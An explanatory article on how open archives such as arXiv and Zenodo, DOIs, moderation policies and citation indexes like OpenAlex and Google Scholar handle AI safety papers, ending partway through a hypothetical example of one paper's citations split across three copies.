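# Relying on Zenodo, arXiv and other open archives in AI safety research: indexing, citation and the reliability of unreviewed papers

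## What are Zenodo, arXiv and a DOI, and what does a DOI say about a paper?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") and Zenodo are open archives: free public repositories where researchers deposit papers, data or code. Both carry work on AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of its researchers test whether models deceive their users or try to work out what happens inside them; others design ways to keep capable systems under human control, or study what companies and governments should require. Their papers are scattered. Some appear in the proceedings of machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, many on arXiv, some on Zenodo, and some only on the website of an AI company or on a forum such as LessWrong. One paper can turn up in several of these places, and the copies may differ.

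Journals and conferences normally use peer review, in which other researchers assess a submitted paper before the editors accept it. The accepted version is called the published version. A preprint is a complete research paper that its authors have made public before peer review or without it. Physics Today (2026) uses "postprint" for a manuscript that a refereed journal has already accepted. arXiv holds both preprints and postprints, so you can't tell from a paper's presence there whether anyone has reviewed it. The archives run their own check, called moderation, in which people or software look at whether a deposit is in scope and not spam, but do not decide whether the paper is correct.

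### The two archives

arXiv began as a mailing list. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a string theorist in Princeton, was emailing unpublished manuscripts to colleagues who wanted to see what their peers were working on. Paul Ginsparg, another theoretical physicist, suggested automating the list and did it himself in 1991, on a computer under a desk at the Los Alamos laboratory, which took in about ten papers a month. A web version followed two years later. Ginsparg brought the archive to Cornell University in 2001, when it was receiving around 3,000 submissions a month; by March 2026, Physics Today reports, the monthly figure had passed 30,000. In July 2026 arXiv left Cornell and became an independent nonprofit. It now holds more than three million articles.

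arXiv only takes papers in eight areas: physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, statistics, economics, and electrical engineering and systems science. Most technical AI safety work fits under computer science, but an essay in moral philosophy or a legal analysis of AI liability fits less easily. Volunteer moderators sort submissions by subject and check that they have some scholarly value, but arXiv says it does not approve a paper's methods or conclusions and that authors are responsible for the contents.

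Zenodo is younger than arXiv and accepts a much wider range of subjects. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built it with OpenAIRE, an EU-supported open-access initiative, because the European Commission wanted a catch-all repository for the research it funded. They launched it in May 2013 and named it after Zenodotus, the first librarian of the Library of Alexandria. *About Zenodo* says the service takes work from every discipline and country and sets no requirements on file format or licence. CERN's *Celebrating the 10th anniversary of Zenodo!* (2023) reports that more than 300,000 researchers were using it by its tenth anniversary. A deposit can be a paper, a dataset, a program or a conference poster, so an AI safety team can put its article on arXiv and the code behind it on Zenodo. Depositors can keep their files closed or hold them back until a set date, so a public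 Zenodo page may describe files that only some people can open.

### How a DOI works

Zenodo and arXiv both attach a DOI, or digital object identifier, to every paper they post. A DOI is a document's permanent registered name and links to its current web page. The DOI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the system under the international standard ISO 26324, explains in *The Identifier* that a DOI can name any physical, digital or abstract object. DOIs are also used outside science, for example for films.

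Every DOI has a prefix and a suffix with a slash between them, as in 10.1000/182. The prefix is "10." followed by a number that belongs to one registering organisation, which chooses the suffix. Zenodo's prefix is 10.5281 and arXiv's is 10.48550.

Suppose an author uploads a paper to Zenodo.

1. When the author publishes the upload, Zenodo makes up a name from its own prefix and a new suffix.
2. It sends that name to a registration agency, along with a short descriptive record (the metadata) that includes the title, the authors, the date and the web address of the paper's page.
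3. The agency registers the name and the address.
4. A reader who later follows the DOI goes first to the DOI Foundation's resolver, a service that looks up the string and redirects the browser to the address on file.
5. If Zenodo ever moves the page, it gives the agency the new address. The DOI stays the same, and old citations go on working.

The last step depends on people doing it. As the DOI Foundation puts it, "Persistence is a function of organizations, not of technology." Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025) describes the ways a DOI can fail. Some genuine DOIs lead to an error page, or to a gambling site that has taken over the old domain, because the publisher never updated the address. Other publishers print a DOI on an article but don't register it, so the resolver finds nothing. Some organizations issue strings that only look like DOIs. One of these, 7.000100/EIJTEM,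 is recognizably fake because it starts with a 7, but others are close to perfect imitations. Readers can test a DOI by pasting the string into the DOI Foundation's resolver by hand. Clicking is not enough, because a web page can display what looks like a DOI and link it to any address.

Twelve agencies register DOIs, and two of them matter for research papers. Most journals use Crossref, while Zenodo and arXiv use DataCite. Crossref's *DataCite* and DataCite's *Who to join?* give almost the same account of how the two differ. Crossref suits organisations with a publishing workflow, where editors select content and later issue corrections to it. DataCite suits organisations that run repositories where researchers deposit their own work. A joint explanation on the site of FORCE11, a group concerned with research communication, rejects the common shorthand "Crossref for articles, DataCite for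 datasets". The Center for Open Science, for instance, has registered its preprints with Crossref and its research projects with DataCite, so a Crossref DOI doesn't prove that a paper has moved past the preprint stage.

Crossref's statistics page for April 2026 listed about 182 million records, and DataCite (2026) counted more than 100 million DOIs, over 36 million of them registered in 2025. The two registries have no common catalogue. Crossref's *Persistent identifiers in research infrastructure policy* (2026) says that users cannot find a record held by one agency through another agency's search system, and that organisations registering elsewhere cannot use certain Crossref services. These include the service that matches preprints with their published versions and Crossmark, which alerts readers to corrections and retractions. The document is a position paper recommending Crossref's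 own infrastructure to governments, so Crossref has an interest in making the gap look wide. But DataCite's page also warns that content registered with the less suitable agency may not appear in some databases.

As a result, an AI safety paper's record can be split between two DOIs. The arXiv copy has a DataCite DOI, and if a journal accepts the paper, the published version normally gets a Crossref DOI. Somebody then has to link the two. arXiv urges authors to enter the journal's DOI in a field it provides, but relies on them to do so. COMET (2025), a collaborative project to improve such records, released 738,474 matches between arXiv preprints and their published counterparts. A program inferred these matches, so each has a confidence score between 0 and 1. They cover arXiv in general, not AI in particular.

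Both agencies ask that each object have only one DOI, because duplicates split a work's citations. The DOI system does not enforce this. An author who uploads the same PDF to arXiv and Zenodo gets a DOI from each, and readers cannot tell from the DOIs that the paper is the same.

### What follows from having a DOI

A DOI shows which document a citation refers to and where to find it, but does not indicate the document's quality. Crossref has been making this point for at least a decade. Ondis (2016), in *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata*, called a DOI "a tool, not a badge of honor" and took its presence to mean only that the owner wants the work cited and thinks it worth preserving. Bartell (2026), in *Share your feedback on the new Crossref Member Practices*, wrote that it is "not a mark of quality or endorsement". According to Bartell, a DOI and its record confirm that an item has been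 published, link to it, and identify the organisation responsible. "Published" here means only that the paper has been made public, not that anyone reviewed it.

arXiv automatically assigns a DOI to every article it accepts, and Zenodo registers one for every upload that goes public, so a DOI from either archive does not distinguish a strong paper from a weak one. According to its help page *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, Zenodo excludes spam and material with no connection to research, but "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions". It leaves that assessment to peer reviewers, expert communities and scholarly channels.

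A journal's Crossref DOI does not guarantee peer review any more than a DataCite DOI does. Bartell writes that Crossref deliberately keeps the barriers to membership low and does not assess what its members produce. The rules Crossref has been drafting during 2026 would give it clearer grounds to expel members for deceptive or fraudulent practices, but it still would not judge the quality of what they publish. A journal with sham peer review can therefore hold real DOIs as long as it remains a member.

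The prefix of a DOI identifies the organisation behind it. A prefix of 10.48550 means that the paper went through arXiv's moderation, and 10.5281 means that somebody deposited it on Zenodo. The reader can then look up what that organisation checks. With either prefix, a journal may have accepted the paper before it was posted or reviewed it since.

### One paper, several versions

Authors revise papers after posting them, and the two archives handle revisions in opposite ways. Since May 2017, when Nielsen (2017), in *Zenodo now supports DOI versioning!*, announced the change, Zenodo has registered two DOIs at the first upload. The version DOI names that one fixed version, and the concept DOI stands for all versions of the deposit together. Each later version then gets a version DOI of its own, while the concept DOI stays as it was. Zenodo's help page *What is DOI versioning?* illustrates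 this with a software package that has had two releases:

| What the DOI names | DOI |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 only | 10.5281/zenodo.60943 |
| Version 1.1 only | 10.5281/zenodo.800648 |
| All versions (concept DOI) | 10.5281/zenodo.705645 |

Technically, all three are ordinary DOIs. A citation of the first will always point to the files of version 1.0, even after later releases, while a citation of the third refers to the package as a whole and links to the newest version.

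A reader who saw only these three DOIs could not tell which was which, or even that they belonged to the same package. The newer release has a higher number than the older one, but the number of the concept DOI, which is not a version, falls between them. The first release probably dates from before 2017, so Zenodo had to add the concept DOI afterwards.

Zenodo leaves version numbers out of its DOIs because a DOI must never change, whereas facts about a document, including its version number, sometimes do. Versions can also be uploaded out of order. Software developers may release 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, then issue 1.2 for users of the older line, so the latest upload is not the highest version. An ending such as ".v2" would not help a computer either, because such endings have no meaning in the DOI system and repositories that use them follow different patterns. Zenodo instead records the relationship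 between versions in the metadata. As its poster *DOI Versioning Done Right* (2018) describes, the DataCite record for each DOI links it to the other versions, and search services can read those links. Human readers have to open the Zenodo page to see the version.

arXiv puts the order in plain sight. Its identifiers give the year and month of posting and then a running number, so arXiv:1710.02185 dates from October 2017. The first version is v1, and each replacement raises the number by one. To cite a particular text, an author adds the ending, as in arXiv:1710.02185v2. The arXiv DOI does not work this way. There is one per paper, in this case 10.48550/arXiv.1710.02185, and it always leads to the latest version. It thus behaves like Zenodo's concept DOI, and arXiv has no equivalent of the version DOI.

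The difference matters because a new version can be a substantially different paper. arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability* notes that titles and author lists may change between versions. It describes authors who post a long conference paper as v1, a shortened summary as v2 and the journal article with extra data as v3, so the latest version may not be the fullest. arXiv also files someone's repeated attempts at a famous proof as versions of a single paper, even when the content changes entirely. A withdrawal is also a version, containing the stated reason but no paper. Because it is the latest version, readers who follow the DOI see it first, though the earlier texts remain available in the version history.

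The biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv handle DOIs much as arXiv does. openRxiv's *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025) explains that they give all versions of a paper one DOI, which leads to the latest version, and that authors can add a version number to the citation by hand. The great majority of citations across preprint servers name no version, but openRxiv sees limited harm in this because most preprints only ever have one. When an AI safety paper has several versions and a citation gives only its arXiv DOI, the reader has to work out from the dates which version the citing author read.

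## What checks does a paper pass before it appears on arXiv or Zenodo?

arXiv screens papers before posting them, whereas Zenodo appears to do most of its screening afterwards. Neither archive tests whether a paper's results are right. But arXiv has become harder to get into since late 2025, because its volunteers face a flood of papers that AI tools wrote in whole or in part. Some of the new rules bear on the kinds of paper that AI safety researchers often write.

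A researcher with no university post might test whether a chatbot hides its mistakes from users and then want to post a first paper.

### Permission to submit to arXiv

arXiv will not take the paper until its author has an endorsement, which is meant as a sign that the author belongs to the scientific community. An endorsement covers one subject area, so a physicist who has posted for years may need a new one for computer science.

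Before 21 January 2026, an email address at a known university or laboratory was usually enough for arXiv to endorse a new author, but it is no longer enough on its own. In mathematics, according to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may endorse an account automatically if its owner has an institutional address and has also registered as an author of a paper that a colleague submitted. Other newcomers have to find an established arXiv author who will vouch for them.

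The researcher in the example has neither an institutional address nor an earlier paper. arXiv recommends asking somebody the researcher knows for an endorsement. Failing that, the researcher can look up related papers on arXiv, click a link that shows which of their authors may endorse, and write to one of them. The researcher sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters in a form before voting for or against. One vote in favour is enough. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the same area that were submitted between three months and five years earlier.

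arXiv asks little of endorsers. They should know the author or see the paper, and should refuse anyone who is ignorant of the basic facts of the field. arXiv does not expect them to read the paper closely or to verify it.

Even so, strangers may find an endorsement hard to get. Martin Monperrus, an arXiv author who receives many requests and blames generative AI for an increase, applies three tests to each one, starting with whether the person has an identity-verified LinkedIn profile. According to *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher asked arXiv for an accommodation in January 2026 after disclosing a disability, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". The researcher posted the letter on Zenodo, which requires no endorsement.

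arXiv's general answer to such complaints is that people without an endorsement can still put their work on their own websites or send it to a journal. It adds that endorsement costs far less than peer review and so helps keep the archive free. One complaint and one endorser's habits can't establish how many sound papers the rule keeps out, in AI safety or anywhere else.

### The moderators

Once the researcher has an endorsement and uploads the paper, it goes to arXiv's volunteer moderators, who number in the hundreds and hold the highest degree in their field. They quickly check its subject and scholarly interest, as arXiv explains in *Volunteer Moderators*. A moderator who sees no problem does nothing, and arXiv posts the paper, so its presence there may mean only that nobody objected to it.

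When moderators object to a paper, they can move it to another category or have arXiv decline it. Besides spam, the possible grounds include plagiarism, falsified data, a lack of originality or significance, an unprofessional tone, and a need for heavy revision. Finding a paper insignificant is a judgement about its quality, even though nobody has rerun the experiment or worked through the proof. arXiv can also decline a paper that a journal has accepted.

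When arXiv declines a paper, its moderators give the authors no feedback. The authors can appeal, and *Appealing a moderation decision* asks them to describe the research in detail and explain why it deserves another look. arXiv will not consider repeated requests that add nothing new. In some cases it requires a journal to accept the paper before it will consider an appeal. The chairs of its subject sections seldom overrule a moderator on content.

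A paper that passes arXiv's checks becomes part of the permanent record. arXiv can still withdraw it for breaking the rules, or add a note of concern to its page.

### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv introduced a further rule for its computer science category. A journal or conference must now peer review and accept a survey, which reviews existing research, or a position paper, which argues for a view, before its author can submit it to arXiv. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. arXiv's reason was that language models had made these papers quick to produce and its moderators could not keep up.

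Some early coverage made the change sound much broader than it was. The technology news site 404 Media corrected an article that implied arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review. The rule doesn't apply to the paper in the example, because that paper reports an experiment.

The rule would apply if the same researcher wrote a survey of methods for detecting deception in language models, or argued that companies should publish the results of their safety tests. Before the rule, such a paper could go online within days and gather comments while a journal considered it, but now it has to wait for the journal's decision. The author can't easily avoid the rule by choosing another subject area, because moderators reclassify papers they think belong elsewhere.

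### Text that nobody checked

arXiv lets authors use AI tools. They must report any significant use, may not list a tool as an author, and take full responsibility for whatever the tool produced. What changed in May 2026 was the penalty. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who then chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that authors could lose the right to submit for a year. As 404 Media reported, he set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

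Such evidence can be a citation to a work that does not exist, or a remark from the chatbot that the author forgot to delete, such as an offer to make further changes or a reminder to replace the sample figures in a table with real ones. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv uses a program to detect suspect papers. Some papers with fabricated references get past it, and readers who spot one can file a complaint.

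The two officials differ slightly on how a suspended author can return. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, Dietterich said that after the year is up, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Sigurðsson said that arXiv requires this "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically drops the condition after three such papers. All co-authors who agreed to be named normally share the responsibility. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration but may suspend that person as well.

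CERN Courier describes the ban as stricter enforcement of existing standards rather than a new rule. Research-integrity experts welcomed it but doubted that arXiv could apply it to so many papers. One of them, quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), also saw a tension with arXiv's mission of sharing research quickly and freely, not checking its quality. Sigurðsson partly concedes that enforcement is difficult. He says there are many possible tools, but testing them and building them into arXiv's system takes a lot of work, and they soon stop being useful as AI models improve and users adapt.

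Because the ban requires incontrovertible evidence, it catches only careless authors. Someone who has a model write an entire paper, then deletes the chatbot's remarks and repairs the references, leaves no such evidence. The high threshold should also protect researchers who study AI output and quote it on purpose, since a paper about fabricated references will contain some even if its authors checked them.

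### Two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. To explain the decision, Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions across the archive rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five submissions.

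Moderators could already restrict unusually prolific authors at their discretion. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026), who supports preprints and disclosed using an AI model to help draft the criticism, argues that if a few authors cause the problem, arXiv should act against them instead of capping everybody's submissions. A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a business that sells fake papers can rotate its submitters. Honest authors have less flexibility, because a rejected paper still counts towards the limit of two and a laboratory that finishes three papers at once has to hold one back. Avasthi also notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose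 more than sixfold in two years, while other categories doubled.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting, and wondered whether it also covers revised versions of old papers. Under arXiv's current rules, the limit applies to new papers, not revisions, but once a paper has reached its fifth version, the author may replace it only once a week.

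So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received 42,152 papers in the cap's first month, another record and about 4 per cent more than in September. One month is little evidence, and submissions might have risen faster without the cap. But if most of the growth comes from more people submitting, a limit on each person will do little to stop it.

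arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Avasthi would have preferred better tools from the start. Under this proposal, software would check whether a paper's statistics can be recomputed from its data, and papers with linked data, code and records of AI use would go through faster. That would suit the chatbot experiment, whose author can attach the code and the transcripts. It would be less help with a philosophical argument about AI risk, which has no data to link to.

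### The same paper on Zenodo

On Zenodo, the researcher opens an account, uploads the PDF, fills in a form and publishes. The paper doesn't need approval from an endorser or subject moderator, and Zenodo's published content rules include no monthly cap. Zenodo excludes work for military purposes, a rule that *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* traces to CERN's founding convention. This could affect a safety researcher working for a defence ministry.

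Zenodo screens chiefly for spam, using machine-learning models that it trained and runs on CERN's own computers, according to its *AI Usage Notice v1.0*. Its advice to depositors, in *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*, suggests what the software looks at. It tells them to choose a specific title, avoid anything that resembles clickbait, and give real names, affiliations and, if they have one, an ORCID (a permanent researcher identifier). It also warns that much of Zenodo's spam comes from people with ordinary Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo addresses. These are all features of the form and the account, so the software could pass a worthless paper with a sober title and a complete form, and might flag a good paper because its depositor used a Gmail address and wrote a two-line description.

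If neither the software nor a member of staff detects spam, Zenodo puts the account on its safelist. *What are the criteria for a user to be safelisted?* states that this check does not review research quality. Users must submit something before Zenodo can safelist them, and its content rules deal more with removing unsuitable deposits than with refusing them. Both points suggest that a deposit usually goes public before anyone has judged it.

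Curated communities are the main exception. A community is a collection of deposits on one theme or from one institution, and its curators decide what to include. Zenodo encourages experts to use communities to pick out sound work. In the EU Open Research Repository, a community for EU-funded research, human curators check every submission against a written policy. Software first compares the title and description with the official record of the grant, but a mismatch alone cannot block the deposit. Curators elsewhere may be more or less strict, so a reader who finds an AI safety paper in a community should look up who runs it and what they check.

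### What Zenodo does not want

Zenodo's long list of unsuitable content, *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, mostly concerns misuse. It rules out advertising, CVs, links to malware, entries that contain only an abstract, and homework that a whole class has uploaded. Journals may not use Zenodo in bulk to avoid paying for DOIs, and publishers may not post papers with false claims of peer review. Diaries, manifestos and opinion pieces are unsuitable if they have no research component.

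Zenodo is more cautious about removing research whose claims are merely wrong or disputed. It may remove such research or label it with links to peer reviews, but it handles these cases under a separate procedure because removing too much could restrict academic freedom. A flawed AI safety paper can therefore stay on Zenodo without breaking any rule.

Zenodo's policy on AI is stricter about where a paper's ideas come from. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* requires every deposit to be based on research by its human authors. They may use AI to edit, translate, write code or search the literature, as long as they check the results, but they may not upload a paper that a model generated from a prompt or present invented data as real. As on arXiv, an AI system cannot be an author, and the human authors are responsible for any errors the AI makes.

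Zenodo expects depositors to say which AI tools they used and for what, but it does not remove a deposit just because they didn't. It acts if the undisclosed use led to a more serious problem, such as fabricated results or references. A Zenodo page that doesn't mention AI is therefore poor evidence that the authors didn't use it. The policy also has no fixed suspension like arXiv's one-year ban.

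Taken literally, the requirement of human research would also exclude a correct result that an AI system found with little help. Zenodo's warning signs include "core ideas, arguments, or findings" that came from AI output. Avasthi, by contrast, regards such work as human science as long as people choose the questions and judge the answers. arXiv's policy is closer to Avasthi's view, since arXiv asks authors to disclose and take responsibility for what their tools did, but not to say who had the idea.

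### How AI safety papers fare

Much of the AI safety literature consists of surveys, policy arguments, research agendas and theory without experiments, and arXiv and Zenodo treat these differently. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists what it typically accepts and refuses. The table compares that list and arXiv's rule on surveys with Zenodo's policies.

| Type of work | arXiv, computer science | Zenodo |
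|---|---|---|
| Experiment on an AI model | Normally suitable | Suitable |
| Survey | Needs prior acceptance by a journal or conference | Suitable if the authors add analysis of their own |
| Position paper | Needs prior acceptance by a journal or conference | Suitable if it has a research component |
| Theory without experiments | Normally suitable if original | Suitable, but speculation presented as fact is a warning sign |
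| Research agenda | May count as a proposal for future research, which arXiv typically refuses | No specific rule against it |
| Very short note | Typically refused | No specific rule against it |
| Code or data without a paper | Typically refused | Suitable |

Several of these boundaries depend on judgement. One moderator might see a paper on open problems in AI safety as original research, while another might see it as a plan for future work. Theoretical papers raise a similar difficulty on Zenodo. An argument that future AI systems would resist being switched off cannot be based on observations of those systems, so its author needs to present it as an argument, not as a finding.

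Rules against AI-generated content are also a problem for researchers who study language models, because it is their data. A deposit for the chatbot experiment, for example, might include thousands of the model's answers. Zenodo considers raw AI output unsuitable as a research product in its own right, but allows it when it is part of the method and the deposit explains how. Describing the prompts and the model should keep the answers within the rules.

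SocArXiv, a social science archive that would suit work on AI policy, went further and restricted papers by topic. In November 2025 it paused submissions on AI topics, which shut out careful work along with the rest. A new policy followed in March 2026. SocArXiv's moderators check papers before they appear and aim to post them within three days if volume allows. Under its *Moderation Policy*, the archive bans people who waste the moderators' time with AI-produced papers that lack original content, a rule based on how a paper was made rather than its topic.

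Surveys and position papers that arXiv now turns away can go in other archives. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the 2025 rule by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to deposit such papers there and get a DOI at once. People outside Stanford can do the same on Zenodo. The existence of these options doesn't show that AI safety authors have moved away from arXiv. To find out, somebody would have to compare what those authors deposited in each archive before and after October 2025.

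## How do search engines and citation indexes find and count these papers?

Many readers find AI safety papers through Google Scholar or a citation index, a database that lists research works and counts the citations between them. Software collects the records, normally without authors submitting their papers, then identifies which records describe the same paper and counts the references it can match. Each service has its own rules for these steps, so the same paper can have 14 citations in one and 40 in another.

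### How a paper gets into an index

arXiv and Zenodo send DataCite a record with each DOI, so an index can copy the records from DataCite without visiting the archives. OpenAlex, a free index run by the nonprofit OurResearch, continuously takes in records from DataCite and Crossref, according to its *How it's built*.

An index can also collect records from the archive itself, which is called harvesting. Repositories list their holdings at a web address in a standard machine-readable format. According to OpenAlex's *Repositories*, the index's software visits roughly 5,000 of these addresses each day. It collects the whole back catalogue on the first visit, then requests every record that has changed since the last successful visit. About 140 million works in OpenAlex, or 44 per cent, have at least one copy in a repository.

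Google Scholar relies on crawling, in which programs follow links across the web and read the papers they find. Under Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, websites should supply each paper's title, author and date in the code of the page. If they don't, the software guesses from the layout, taking the largest text at the top of the first page as the title. It then looks for a heading such as "References" to identify the works the paper cites. Each file can be at most 5 MB. The guidelines don't require peer review, and an author who puts a suitable PDF on a personal web page can expect it to appear in Google Scholar within several weeks.

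Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week but usually takes six to nine months to update one it already lists. Updates may take years for papers on very large websites. Its entry for a preprint can therefore stay out of date long after the paper has passed peer review.

### Where OpenAlex puts a Zenodo paper

OpenAlex documents its methods in detail. Scopus, Web of Science and many library systems draw on its data, so its errors can spread to them. On 4 November 2025 it switched to new software, codenamed Walden. OpenAlex's *xpac* reports that the change added more than 190 million works, including everything in DataCite and the holdings of thousands of repositories.

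Most users don't see these additions because OpenAlex put them in a separate expansion corpus of about 190 million works, and an ordinary search covers only the core corpus, which now has more than 320 million. According to OpenAlex's *Expansion corpus*, the two are separate because many of the added records contain little more than a title and an identifier, and because suddenly doubling the number of results would have broken people's queries and dashboards.

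Where OpenAlex puts a paper that exists only on Zenodo depends on when it first added the record. Papers first added at the November 2025 rebuild went into the expansion if OpenAlex found no matching work, and papers added since then go into the core. A paper posted in June 2026 should therefore appear in an ordinary search, but one posted in June 2024 may not.

Some older Zenodo papers were already in OpenAlex before the rebuild and are probably still in the core. OpenAlex's *2024 in Review* counted 6.4 million DataCite records by the end of that year. A July 2024 release note, quoted in Schubert (2026), says OpenAlex removed 187,452 works because their Zenodo records no longer existed, so it had already been indexing Zenodo deposits. The core also includes Zenodo copies of any date that OpenAlex has matched to a published paper, but it lists each as a copy of that paper.

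This sorting could mislead anyone measuring how fast AI safety research on Zenodo is growing. The default view omits some papers from before November 2025 but not later ones, so the count would jump even if authors deposited papers at a steady rate. Searching both corpora avoids the problem. The setting for this in OpenAlex's programming interface is "corpus=all", and each work's "is_xpac" field shows whether it belongs to the expansion.

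arXiv has gaps of its own. Miura (2025), an OpenAlex user, compared the index with the preprint servers' holdings three weeks after the rebuild and found most servers more than 98 per cent complete. For arXiv, about 24 per cent of computer science papers were missing, as were 37 per cent in quantitative biology and 74 per cent in astrophysics. Most of the missing papers dated from 2007 to 2021, and Miura suspected that the cause was arXiv's late adoption of DOIs, in 2022. This is one user's calculation, and some of the papers may have been in the expansion. But if the figure for computer science also holds for AI safety, a citation analysis based on OpenAlex could leave out a good part of the field's early technical work.

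The labels on OpenAlex's records have also changed. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies of the database from before and after the rebuild, including the expansion, for works published between 2018 and 2024. Records from repositories rose from 7.1 million to 45.4 million, while records from conferences fell by 42 per cent. The fall matters for AI because much peer-reviewed machine-learning research appears at conferences. Some of those papers may have lost their label but stayed in the database, since records with no source type grew by 68 per cent. Haupka also found more references in articles from many publishers, including a rise of 15 per cent for the engineering publisher IEEE. A paper's citation count can therefore rise because OpenAlex now captures more references, even if no new work has cited it.

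Until February 2026, OpenAlex did not identify the source repository for 20.6 million of its works, so a search limited to one repository could miss papers that OpenAlex held. Priem (2026) announced the correction in *Data update (repository source attribution fix)*.

OpenAlex also labels copies as submitted, accepted or published, but the labels are not reliable enough to show whether a paper has passed peer review. Repository managers' most common complaint to OpenAlex is that it labels accepted or published papers as submitted.

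### How an index decides that two records are one paper

OpenAlex aims to have one entry, called a work, for each paper and to list every copy under it. A shared DOI is the best evidence that two records belong together, because the match is exact. When a repository's record has no DOI, OpenAlex instead matches the title and the name of at least the first author.

OpenAlex often counts a Zenodo copy of a published paper as a separate work, even when both copies have the same title, authors and PDF. The Zenodo copy has a DOI, so OpenAlex doesn't fall back on the title, but that DOI is different from the publisher's. OpenAlex warns repositories that such a record "looks to us like a different paper".

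The remedy is to include the publisher's DOI in the repository's record too. But if it is listed in the field for related items with the DOIs of the paper's code and dataset, OpenAlex treats them all as entries in the paper's reference list.

arXiv papers can split in the same way. OpenAlex's documentation describes an arXiv preprint as one of the copies it groups under a work. Yet Miura values OpenAlex for research on preprints partly because it counts citations to a preprint and to its journal version separately. Probably it merges some pairs and misses others.

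Matching papers by title is unreliable because authors change titles. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) posted a study of bought citations on arXiv as *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. A year later the journal Scientific Reports published it as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers* (2025). A program that compared titles would treat these as two studies by the same four people. It needs a record that lists both DOIs to connect them. Crossref's *on metadata enrichment* mentions the relation "is preprint of" for this purpose.

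An index can also list successive versions of one deposit as separate works. Shook (2026), in *Dataset Versions Not Connected?*, noticed that OpenAlex listed two versions of a social science dataset without linking them, each with its own citation count. Another user replied that Zenodo deposits have a similar problem, because OpenAlex's entry for one of them left out the concept DOI, which identifies all its versions together. A third user had found a dataset of seven files listed as eight datasets. DataCite's records contain the missing links, which OpenAlex could import. These reports cover only a handful of records, mostly datasets, and do not show how often the problem affects papers.

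### Five other services

Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* says that it groups the versions of a work and pools their citations. If its software can read the publisher's full text, that becomes the main version, and the preprint is grouped under it. Google Scholar accepts websites that consist mainly of scholarly articles, which describes arXiv better than Zenodo, with its mix of deposits. It is therefore safer for a Zenodo depositor to search for the paper's title than to assume that Google Scholar has it.

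Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers more than 200 million papers. Its *Librarian Resources* page lists arXiv as a partner, along with Unpaywall, a service that finds free copies of papers. The page doesn't list Zenodo, but Semantic Scholar also runs its own web crawler, so it can find papers elsewhere. It usually shows an arXiv preprint and the conference version as one paper.

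Web of Science, Clarivate's subscription index, keeps preprints in a separate collection, the Preprint Citation Index. NISO's *Clarivate's Preprint Citation Index Goes Live!* (2023) reported that the collection opened with nearly two million preprints from five repositories and would add more than a dozen other repositories that year. Clarivate's help page, *Preprint Citation Index*, lists the same five, which include arXiv (covered back to 1991) but not Zenodo, and says that over 20 more will follow. Clarivate links a preprint to its published version but keeps a separate record for each. It excluded preprints from its citation metrics at launch and now offers counts with and without them.

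Elsevier's Scopus is stricter. Its help page *What are preprints?*, last updated in August 2024, lists arXiv among four sources, with coverage from 2017 onwards. Digital Scholarship (2023) lists seven servers. Neither list includes Zenodo. Scopus shows preprints only for authors who already have a peer-reviewed publication in its database, so a newcomer whose first AI safety paper is on arXiv doesn't appear there. It keeps the preprint and the article as separate, unlinked records, and leaves out citations to and from preprints.

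OpenAIRE helped create Zenodo and has the most direct connection to it. *What is OpenAIRE?* explains that Zenodo sends its records to OpenAIRE, which also makes them visible in the European Commission's portal for the projects it funds. OpenAIRE also draws on DataCite, so it can include arXiv papers, and it removes duplicates when it combines its sources.

| Service | arXiv | Zenodo | Preprint and published version |
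|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Yes, with gaps | Yes, partly in the expansion | Merged if the records match |
| Google Scholar | Yes | Possible, but not guaranteed | Grouped, with pooled citations |
| Semantic Scholar | Yes | Not a named partner | Usually merged |
| Web of Science, Preprint Citation Index | Yes, from 1991 | Not listed | Linked, but separate |
| Scopus | Yes, from 2017, for some authors | Not listed | Separate and unlinked |
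| OpenAIRE | Yes, through DataCite | Yes, directly | Merged if it detects the duplicate |

### An invented example: 40 citations, three records

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests whether a chatbot hides its mistakes and posts the paper on Zenodo in May 2025 and on arXiv in July. A machine-learning conference publishes it in December. Forty later papers cite it, each listing only one of the three copies.

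| Copy cited | By peer-reviewed papers | By arXiv preprints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| arXiv | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Zenodo | 1 | 4 | 5 |
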